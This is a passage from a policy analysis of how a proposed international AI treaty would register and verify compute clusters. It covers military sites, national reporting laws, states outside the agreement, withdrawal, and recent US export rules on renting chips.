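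Article VII allows monitoring to differ at sensitive sites, which might have more automated equipment, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during those visits. The version published by If Anyone Builds It said only that verification would depend on a site's sensitivity and how likely it was to do AI work. Inspectors would still have to establish that a sensitive site was not being used for dangerous AI activities, and the rule that operators must switch off unverifiable hardware has no military exception.

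Scher and colleagues worry that countries could see unequal rules as unfair, which could make the agreement less viable. For example, a university in India might have to admit foreign inspectors and keep cameras in its server room, while an American intelligence agency would need only a sealed meter. The draft doesn't define a sensitive site, and every government would have a reason to claim that its sites were sensitive. The United States and China would have the most bargaining power because each can veto the Body's decisions. Negotiators could make the rules fairer by fixing the number of sensitive sites for each country, or by requiring more frequent automated checks wherever inspectors had less access.

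The host would worry that foreign-made automated equipment was spying, and the other side would worry that the host had tampered with it. The two governments could build the devices together and pick some at random to take apart, but they would need to do this before anyone installed them in a secret building.

A warship carrying three eight-chip H100 servers would exceed the draft's limit but have no fixed address, and read literally, the draft might require its navy to give 14 days' notice before each voyage. The draft also does not specify who would declare an American cluster on a base in Germany. Under the Defense Department's nuclear rules, the national security exclusion does not apply abroad, so the United States has to arrange any protection with the host country. An AI treaty would need a similar arrangement or a rule making the owner responsible.

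### How much military AI runs in commercial data centres

No public figures show how the United States or China divides its military AI work between government and commercial data centres, but American evidence shows that the US military relies heavily on commercial companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to run their AI on classified networks (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are security standards for cloud services that handle classified data, with Level 7 for top secret and other highly sensitive work (DefenseScoop 2026). Because these levels are security standards, a site's level does not establish who owns its chips.

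Anthropic was not among the eight. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks as part of a toolkit from the software company Palantir, even though the administration had tried to ban Claude from government work. A commercial model can thus reach a military network through another company's product, which a list of clusters would not show.

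The military also has a large unclassified system, GenAI.mil, which started in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, according to Joshua Marcuse's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (CNAS, 2026). Marcuse says the defence establishment has traditionally insisted on separate, government-only data centres. He argues that military demand for AI will far exceed what those can supply, but gives no figures for either. He wants the Pentagon to find secure ways to use ordinary commercial infrastructure. Marcuse directs defence strategy at Google's public sector business, which would benefit from that change.

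Judging by one published figure, some important military work may need few chips. DefenseScoop quotes a Pentagon official who reported 894 million tokens a day in agentic workflows, in which AI systems carry out tasks in several steps. A token is a piece of text, often a short word. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP a day for this work. Around 21 H100s could do that at 10% of their top speed.

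The official's figure probably leaves out a lot of other military AI use, and the model size is an assumption. Still, the calculation suggests that such a workload could run on a few servers on a base or a tiny part of a commercial site, so nobody could identify it from the size of the cluster.

Outsiders know little about what the military uses these systems for. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) criticised the Pentagon for not explaining this to Congress or the public. If Congress can't get a clear answer, a foreign inspector without a treaty right to one wouldn't either.

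Less public evidence is available about China. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, so its sites may also be mixed. Epoch AI's sales data do not show whether any of the chips in China without a named owner are military.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the same change in the United States, with commercial models, cloud infrastructure and operational data coming together on classified networks as a lasting system for producing military AI. If the Chinese government shared this view, it would probably treat large American commercial sites as part of the military, and would not accept an exemption that let the Pentagon decide which ones to close to inspectors.

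*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that restrict particular military uses of AI. States might not need to check civilian chips if they were confident that their intelligence services could find every relevant military site. But some dangerous military uses may not need a recognisable site. The paper suggests that chips with built-in controls could help rule out such uses on civilian hardware, for example by blocking training on certain kinds of risky biological data outside controlled facilities.

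*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes monitoring and limiting computing power only for military AI. This would avoid many objections about privacy, innovation and economic competitiveness. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that computing power predicts risk better for military systems than for AI in general. The small workload calculated above casts doubt on this, since a military system can matter a great deal without using many chips. A military-only limit would also be easy to evade if the Pentagon could buy a model a company had trained for civilian customers.

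### Exemption, partial declaration or separation

Fully exempting military clusters would be the easiest choice for the armed forces to accept, but it would leave the number, location and use of military chips unverified. It would also weaken the search for undeclared civilian clusters, because a government that could not account for 50,000 chips could say they were military and refuse further questions. Once a treaty stopped companies from training better models, exempt sites would be the only places where anyone could still train them, even if the military had mainly used company-trained models until then.

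A small quota of exempt chips would not solve the problem, because even 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ban in 12 days.

A state could instead declare that a military cluster exists and how large it is, without revealing its workloads. This resembles the nuclear rule under which a state reports how much material it has withdrawn from inspection. Inspectors could count the chips under managed access, match them to sales records, and calculate the cluster's maximum computing capacity, but they would have no evidence of what the chips were being used for.

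How much that matters depends on the training limit. A declared military cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours, so it could break the MIRI draft's ban 38 times between two updates of the register. The same cluster would need more than six years to reach Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP. Under a treaty with a limit that high, other countries might need to know only the size of military clusters, provided the clusters stayed small and could not work together.

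Verified shutdown gives the strongest assurance at a declared site. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were off without seeing any data, and only undeclared clusters would remain unverified. But no military would switch off systems it relied on, so shutdown would be realistic only for spare or outdated chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets, and estimates that separating them would take one to two years. The military could then keep working while inspectors examined commercial sites more freely. However, separation would go against the Pentagon's growing use of commercial AI and require more government-only data centres. It would also leave the work at those military sites unverified unless the treaty added another check.

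One option is to divide military chips into groups of no more than 16, with only slow links between groups, so that no group could quickly finish a banned training run. Inspectors could examine the cables while the host kept every screen covered. The military could still run finished models that fit within one group. Inspectors would not know which models it ran or whether it used them for forbidden AI research, and they would have to return often enough to make sure nobody had changed the cables.

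## National laws that would oblige private operators to report

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and companies own most of the large clusters outside the military. Article V of the MIRI draft requires each state to register the clusters on its territory. A government can order its army to list its chips, but an American cloud company would not have to help until domestic law required it to.

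Suppose a company in Ohio owned 500 H100s when the United States joined the treaty. Congress would pass a statute requiring owners to report, and an agency would write rules on forms, deadlines and units of measurement. After the company filed its report, the agency would compare it with sales records and perhaps inspect the site. A national office would then combine all the reports into the register for the Coalition Technical Body. If the agency defined a cluster too narrowly, the United States could submit an incomplete register even though every company had obeyed the law.

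Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban substances that damage the ozone layer. After the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The chemical weapons law is the closer precedent because it requires companies to file reports and covers foreign inspections of their premises.

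### How American chemical companies report

The Act made the State Department the national authority, which deals with the convention's international body, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Commerce Department wrote the main rules for industry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

Companies that make, use, import or export chemicals covered by the convention must keep records and file reports, subject to thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*, for example, requires a plant site to file an annual declaration if it makes more than 30 metric tons of a Schedule 3 chemical such as phosgene. The site must also declare additional planned production in advance. The Act directs officials to collect only the minimum the OPCW needs and avoid asking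 for information that companies already report under another law.

A company can refuse an inspection for any reason or none, and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the site must file reports and that the inspectors chose it under the convention's rules. The judge normally hears only the government's side. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

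A challenge inspection is harder to arrange. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act. The president can also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention lets any member request an inspection of any facility.

### Protecting business secrets

In 1993, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the plans for chemical inspections. It found an unavoidable trade-off between gathering enough information to verify compliance and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing in advance. The 1998 Act lets the Defense Department help them prepare, at no cost to small businesses.

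An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies cannot join, so a company need not fear that an arms control visit will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation. Inspectors cannot examine pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it, and samples cannot leave the country for analysis. An official or international inspector who wilfully leaks a company's secrets can go to prison for up to five years.

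A company can also sue the United States for compensation if an international inspector takes or discloses its secrets. Once the company presents enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove it. If the government is held liable, it must try to recover the money, and the Act requires sanctions of at least ten years against the inspector responsible.

Much of this would suit data centres. Keeping tax and competition officials out of inspections might make companies more willing to cooperate, and a rule like the one on samples could require inspectors to rerun training jobs at a secure site in the host country. The limit on research data would not work, because Article IV of the MIRI draft requires all the training code and data for a monitored run, and an AI company would regard these as some of its most valuable secrets.

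The penalties are also too small. As enacted, the 1998 Act allows a fine of up to $5,000 for each failure to keep a record or file a report, about a sixth of the price of one H100. The fine for blocking an inspection is up to $25,000 a day. An operator that kept inspectors away from 10,000 H100s for a year would owe at most about $9.1 million, or 3% of what the chips cost. Anyone who knowingly breaks these rules can also go to prison for up to a year, which might worry an executive more than the fine. A cluster law would probably need much larger fines or a power to confiscate unregistered chips. The Act allows confiscation for chemical weapons offences and leaks of business secrets, but not for failing to report.

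### The American plan for cluster reports

The United States has already tried to collect reports on AI clusters. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster. Each report would give the cluster's location and total computing power.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful AI models. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify Commerce every quarter of any covered cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

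The quarterly schedule is close to the MIRI draft's 90-day updates. The draft's register covers only existing clusters, so the advance notice would be a useful addition. Because the largest sites are growing quickly, a list of planned clusters would help inspectors know where to go next.

The Commerce proposal covered only machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second, with a combined top speed above 10^20 operations per second. At the MIRI draft's figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100, that is about 101,000 chips, or about 6,300 times the draft's limit of 16. Commerce did not specify the numerical precision, and at 8 bits about 50,500 H100s would be enough.

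A company with 50,000 H100s would have fallen below the threshold at either precision, yet it could perform 10^24 FLOP of training, the level at which the MIRI draft bans it, in under six hours. The threshold was deliberately high because the order was meant to find the few companies that could train the largest models. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

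Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds. This objection is stronger against the rules on models, because the amount of computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, than against a hardware inventory, where officials want to know computing capacity itself.

The proposed rule also had gaps in its wording. It applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a company that already owned one and was not expanding it could argue that it had nothing to report, although the introduction suggests Commerce wanted such clusters included. The topics that the rule required Commerce to ask about all concerned AI models, though Commerce could have added questions about chips and locations.

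President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. If a registry depends on an executive order, a president can end it in a day, whereas Congress would have to repeal a statute. Other countries would therefore have good reason to ask for a statute before relying on American reports.

Even if the order had survived, Commerce could not simply have forwarded the reports to an international body. It planned to collect them under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry for national defence. According to the Federal Register notice, the act prohibits disclosing this information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. A cluster statute would need a clause like the one in the 1998 chemical weapons law, which provides for information to go to the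 OPCW and other member states.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

Nothing of the same scope appears to have replaced the federal order by late 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. It deals with safety plans and incidents but does not require developers to inventory their hardware.

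The European Union comes closest to having a list of clusters, though it collects the information to improve energy efficiency. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and the reporting rules that followed require data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their location, owner, operator, installed power and energy use to a European database every year. Sites used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt.

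The European threshold of 500 kW would power about 500 H100s, at roughly 1 kW each. That is about 200 times lower than the American threshold but about 30 times higher than the MIRI draft's. The European rule also covers ordinary data centres and does not require operators to list their AI chips. European governments could use the database to decide whom to contact, then ask those operators for chip types and serial numbers. They would need new legal powers to do this and to pass the answers to a foreign body.

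The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when the compute used to train a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could use this notice to ask which cluster the developer used, but the notice is about the model, and the cluster may be outside Europe.

China requires providers of many public AI services to file information about their algorithms with the internet regulator. It also reviews the energy use of large construction projects. Rules issued in 2023 cover those expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, equivalent to a constant load of about 570 kW. The reviews should therefore cover new sites down to roughly the same size as the European database does. Officials could use them to find many of the sites that house AI chips, though neither system is designed to count the chips.

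None of these systems could produce the register that the MIRI draft requires. The European and Chinese energy records are the better starting point because they cover sites of a few hundred chips, while the American proposal would have identified only companies that were already known.

### Compensation for moved chips

The MIRI draft would make owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents move their chips to larger sites. American owners would argue that this is a taking of private property, which requires compensation. The government would reply that the owners could still use the chips over the internet.

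*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) would help the chip owners, because the Supreme Court held that a rule requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, even though the growers kept an interest in any proceeds. Chip owners would lose less, since they would keep title and use, so a court might award only moving costs and lost working time, or nothing. Buying the chips outright would settle the question of compensation. If one in twenty of the chips sold through 2025 were in clusters small enough to move, buying them all would cost about $31 billion at 2025 H100 prices.

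Owners would also need quick decisions. The 1998 Act requires a company to give a year's notice before filing a compensation claim, so that the government can first seek redress by other means. An owner's chips could lose much of their value in that time.

### Foreign inspectors in private buildings

The chemical weapons law limits most declared sites to one routine inspection a year under an administrative warrant, whereas the MIRI draft calls for continuous monitoring. Congress could require a licence to operate a large cluster and make monitoring a condition of the licence, as it effectively does for nuclear power plants. Companies would probably challenge this in court, and judges might not accept foreign inspectors as readily as American ones.

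The MIRI draft gives the host country 24 hours to open a site suspected of housing an undeclared cluster once the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection. If the owner of a site in the United States refused entry and the government could not show a judge probable cause, the country would have to break either its own law or the treaty.

A mandatory register would make probable cause easier to show. If failing to register a cluster were a crime, a dealer's sales records showing 50 H100s delivered to an unregistered warehouse might justify a warrant without any evidence about what the chips were computing. An anonymous tip would be much weaker grounds, and intelligence agencies might not want to show a judge how they had obtained their evidence.

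### Who would have to file the report

One company may own a building, another the chips inside it, and a third may rent those chips to an AI developer. The 2024 proposal applied to whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, but did not specify whether a developer with a three-year lease "possessed" it. The developer and the company renting out the chips might both report them, or each might assume the other had done so.

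Congress could make the site's operator responsible for reporting all the hardware in the building and require tenants to supply the details. The operator could then add up chips that belonged to different tenants, which the MIRI draft counts together if they are in the same building. Only the operator could notice when the total passed the limit, but it would need a legal right to ask what was in tenants' locked cages.

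A company's foreign sites could also be listed twice. The American proposal covered foreign branches of American companies, so the United States would have listed a branch's data centre in Norway. Under the MIRI draft, Norway would declare the same site because it is on Norwegian territory. Serial numbers would reveal the duplicate, but it would be simpler for each country to declare only what is within its borders.

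A purely territorial rule could miss clusters that span borders. If a company trained one model on ten H100s in Germany and ten in France, the draft would treat all 20 as a single cluster, but each government would know about only the ten on its territory. To identify the full cluster, either the company would have to report all of it to both governments, or each government would have to ask its operators about partner sites abroad.

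### Whether 120 days is enough

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for how quickly a country can impose reporting rules on industry. The United States ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, and Congress took almost 18 months to pass the implementing law. The Commerce Department published its first rules for industry on 30 December 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The State Department published its companion rule on samples, records and inspections the same day, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The process from ratification to published rules took 979 days, about eight times as long as the MIRI draft allows for a complete register.

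Governments could move faster if they considered the matter urgent and already had the legal powers. The US Commerce Department issued its AI survey 88 days after Biden's order, but only to companies it had already identified, and it took 317 days from the order to propose a rule for regular reporting. A register that included every university and small company with more than 16 H100s would involve far more people, many of whom would not know that the law applied to them.

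The draft's 120-day deadline, which runs from the agreement's entry into force, is realistic only if states pass their laws and test their reporting systems beforehand. Negotiators could delay entry into force until the main countries were ready.

Moving the chips could take longer still. According to the commentary accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but might have to build more capacity before consolidating smaller clusters. Few countries could build that capacity in four months. The treaty could keep the 120-day deadline for reports and allow longer for the move, provided that owners needed permission to sell or relocate their chips in the meantime.

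## Clusters in states outside the agreement

A country that never joined would have no duty to pass reporting laws, admit inspectors or limit training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

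### Why one cluster could be enough

The 72 SS-23 missiles outside the INF Treaty did the treaty little damage, because a few dozen missiles in Eastern Europe barely changed the military balance. MIRI argues that AI is different because a superintelligence built in any country would endanger every other country. Governments that doubt this might still refuse to stop because they fear that a rival outside the agreement would overtake them.

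A state outside the agreement with 100,000 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, could match the compute of the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in roughly two months. Most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, but other countries have clusters or plans on this scale. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would help build a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi, enough to power around a million H100s. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs across its sites.

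The threat would grow if the non-member kept improving its methods and adding chips. If it began with only 3,000 H100s and each year doubled its chips and cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three, then after two years it could match today's largest run in under two months. This is a pessimistic case, since the threefold gain comes from the work of researchers worldwide, most of whom would be in member countries that restricted such research. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage.

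Non-members could also weaken the agreement without racing. A member government might secretly move its forbidden research to a laboratory abroad. A few leading researchers might emigrate and speed up a foreign project considerably. Companies outside the agreement could sell cheaper AI services because they paid nothing for monitoring, and their competitors would press their own governments not to join.

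### Denying chips and computing time

The MIRI draft's mildest response is to keep chips away from non-members. Article VI presumes denial for any sale to them of AI chips or the machines that make them. Other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which include most phone and laptop processors, could go to non-members only if the Coalition Technical Body authorised and tracked the sale. This would give the coalition a lot of leverage but also require an enormous amount of paperwork for ordinary electronics.

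Refusing to supply chips to countries outside the agreement could work well against new clusters. If the United States, China and their close partners all took part, no outside country could easily replace the few companies that make advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. China's participation matters because it has a growing chip industry and could otherwise supply the countries that members refused.

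Chips already outside the coalition are a harder problem. MIRI expects them to break down and become obsolete, but this would be slow. If 5% failed each year, a country with 100,000 chips would still have about 77,000 after five years. Smuggling would add to the stock, as it has in China since 2022. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips must therefore join. The notes to the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* suggest banning the production of all new AI chips if smuggling proved impossible to stop, although members would then lose access to new chips too.

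Under the draft, companies in non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also ban these rentals, or stop non-members from using AI models over the internet. A ban would put non-members at a greater disadvantage, but it would also give them a stronger reason to build their own clusters, where nobody could monitor the work. Supervised rental therefore seems the better starting point.

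The draft is also meant to keep expertise from leaving member states. Members may not fund, teach, host, supervise or publish prohibited research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to do such work. It also wants members to pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that a foreign government would have to outbid members to recruit them.

### From intelligence to force

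The coalition would have no right to inspect a country that had not joined, so it would depend on satellites, sales records and informants. Article X encourages but does not require members to share what they learn about dangerous AI work in non-member countries. Its asylum provisions cover people who report any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, so an engineer from a non-member country could use them.

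Under Article XII, the coalition would first respond to a dangerous project with economic pressure. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members. Sanctions have a mixed record, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

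The last step in the draft is "protective actions". A member could sabotage a project through its computer networks, seize its chips, or destroy them with a military strike. The member would need credible evidence, and the action would have to be necessary and proportionate. As soon as security allowed, the member would have to publish what it was targeting and under what conditions it would stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to change a government or take territory, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

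These safeguards have gaps, because the Executive Council reviews each action only after it has begun and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Under the draft, a single member could also strike a data centre without the Council's approval, whereas inspecting a suspected site in a member country requires both superpowers to agree.

The draft also defines dangerous projects broadly, treating any unauthorised development above its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A university outside the agreement could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit by training a translation model, at a cost of about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate. The proportionality requirement should rule out an airstrike on the university, but negotiators could make this much clearer by allowing force only against far larger training runs.

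Other proposals are less forceful. Trager and colleagues would rely on trade penalties, and Miotti would rely on the Security Council. Belfield's partnership of American allies would not initially include China. A trade penalty is less likely to start a war, but it might take years to work, and a large cluster could complete a forbidden training run in hours.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must move all its covered clusters to places the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. It must also give up its advanced chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to protective actions after leaving.

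The aim is to stop a country from joining, buying chips freely and then leaving with them. For the same reason, the draft is stricter about chip-making equipment, and even a sale of this equipment between two members needs the Council's consensus. AI chips last only a few years, but a factory could keep supplying a country with chips for much longer after it left.

The rule might work against a small country that depends on trade, but it seems unlikely to work against the United States, which would have to surrender or disable most of the world's largest AI sites just when it had decided that the agreement threatened its supreme interests. China would face a similar demand. If either refused, the draft's only remaining responses would be sanctions or force against a nuclear power.

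Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either side shut them down permanently. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The parties could also put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. Each arrangement would make leaving harder, but a shutdown switch would also let a hostile government or a skilled hacker disable another country's AI services during an unrelated crisis. Licences that expired gradually would be safer because they would leave time to negotiate before the chips stopped.

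### A special arrangement for Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to its joining the AI agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could instead declare itself bound by the agreement and accept routine or challenge inspections. This follows a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

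Such an arrangement would need to cover trade as well as inspections. As a non-member, Taiwan would by default be denied chip-making equipment, and TSMC would need special permission to replace its machines. Taiwan's government would also want to know whether Chinese inspectors could enter TSMC's factories and whether Beijing could list Taiwanese clusters in China's register. An international agency carries out the inspections under the nuclear arrangement, but the MIRI draft leaves most monitoring to member states. Negotiators would probably have to give the Coalition Technical Body its own inspectors for Taiwan.

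### Reasons to join and reasons to refuse

The main benefit of joining would be the right to own large clusters and use them for permitted work. Members could also buy new chips and use the coalition's clusters for socially useful projects. MIRI proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries, and expects the founding members to pay for most of the early monitoring. Countries might also join because they believed an uncontrolled race would endanger them.

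The United States and China would make the rules, while other members could only recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would lose its clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects where power over AI lies, that a small Council can act quickly, and that other countries could negotiate seats on it. These arguments explain why the superpowers would want the structure, but they give India or France little reason to accept it. Countries will join unequal agreements, as the 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have done, but no two parties can rewrite that treaty on their own.

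Countries might also fear losing their AI industries. The training limit would apply to American and Chinese companies too, but those companies already have powerful models and could keep selling them. A country whose developers had not yet trained such a model would be forbidden to catch up. Access to shared clusters would help its hospitals and factories more than its AI companies. Freely available models would reduce the disadvantage, as would the draft's encouragement of specialised systems for fields such as medicine and robotics.

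The most serious objection is that enforcement could cause the war it was meant to prevent. A non-member would not have agreed to treat a strike on its data centre as legitimate, and might well retaliate. Scher and colleagues answer that force is a last resort and that stating the threat openly makes its use less likely. They point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Those examples show that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a strike on Russia or India, which do, would be far more dangerous.

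MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. By MIRI's reasoning, even one country building superintelligence outside the agreement would be too many. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on persuading nuclear-armed countries to join, because the coalition could not safely coerce them.

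### Pax Silica and the American rule on rented chips

By late 2026 the United States had begun to organise its partners and restrict the use of its chips in other countries, but for purposes different from those of the proposed treaties. Pax Silica is an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains. Its founding declaration of December 2025 calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

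On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to setting up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The signatories also intend to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA (2026). These commitments do not limit training or require a list of clusters for an international body.

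The group could still be useful to a later agreement, because its members include several countries whose cooperation export denial would need. Jacob Helberg, the American official who convened the meeting, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News's *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Taiwan takes part as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, which is another example of its inclusion without full membership. China is not a member, and its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept Pax Silica as the basis for a shared register.

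The US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips at almost the same time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates it to 15 November, while other law firms give 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November. Companies in China had been able to rent American chips in third countries even when they could not buy them. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

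The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the MIRI draft also uses. It equals about 750 H100s, or 47 times the draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. A Chinese company could rent just under that amount without triggering the rule and still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit also applies across linked data centres that share work, so a company could not avoid it by spreading one training run over several sites.

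The rule depends on who the customer is, whereas the MIRI draft's provisions depend on what the chips compute. A Chinese hospital group renting 1,000 H100s to read X-rays would trigger the licence requirement, but a British company training a very large model on the same chips would not. The rule also applies only to chips under American export jurisdiction.

The Commerce Department's export rule creates records that a register could use. Suppliers must keep evidence of how data centres check their customers, and according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), they must assume the worst if a data centre refuses to provide it. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there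 if they report every month. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Singapore and the Emirates had both just signed the San Francisco Declaration, so membership of Pax Silica does not give a country unrestricted access to chips.

The records might not last. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A court could decide that the department needed that law first. An earlier attempt to control the spread of chips, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, capped the total computing power that dozens of countries could import, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates (Hughes Hubbard & Reed,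 *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

Malaysia may introduce something closer to a cluster declaration. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government could use these disclosures to estimate how many chips each site holds, and could share the figures with an international body if it later joined an agreement.

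## Whether the United States and China would declare their largest clusters

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to declare its AI clusters, as far as accounts of their talks show. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking, but neither promise covers an inventory of chips. A treaty like the MIRI draft can't start without both countries, so a registry depends on whether each decides that declaring its clusters is in its own interest.

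Public statements are a poor guide to whether the United States and China would declare their largest clusters. On 24 September 2026, hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Yet his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already proposed a formal channel with China for reporting AI incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

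### What each side would gain from a count

Declaring the largest sites would reveal the least, because outsiders have already found many of them, especially in the United States. If the American government gave China a list of its ten largest data centres and their approximate capacity, Chinese analysts would learn little that they couldn't read online. They would learn more from chip types, serial numbers and network links.

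A Chinese list would probably be more useful to the United States than an American list would be to China, because less is public about China's chips. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is so wide that China could have held anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, even if the rest of Epoch's estimate for the country is right. The difference of about 1.3 million could match the compute of the largest known training run in under five days if the chips worked together at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

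Uncertainty on that scale could produce another "missile gap", and a believable count could help prevent one even if neither side accepted limits on training. Bessent made a similar argument for the incident channel, saying that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

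### What a declaration would expose

China's most obvious problem is the smuggled chips. A full entry under the MIRI draft would include serial numbers, which American investigators could try to match with the chips' original buyers to identify smugglers and close their routes. If China left those chips out, its initial declaration would be false.

Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips that arrived before the agreement and let inspectors attach new tags instead of reading the old serial numbers. The United States would have to accept that hundreds of thousands of illegally exported chips could legitimately stay in China. That would be hard to ask of Congress, but without an amnesty there would be no count of those chips.

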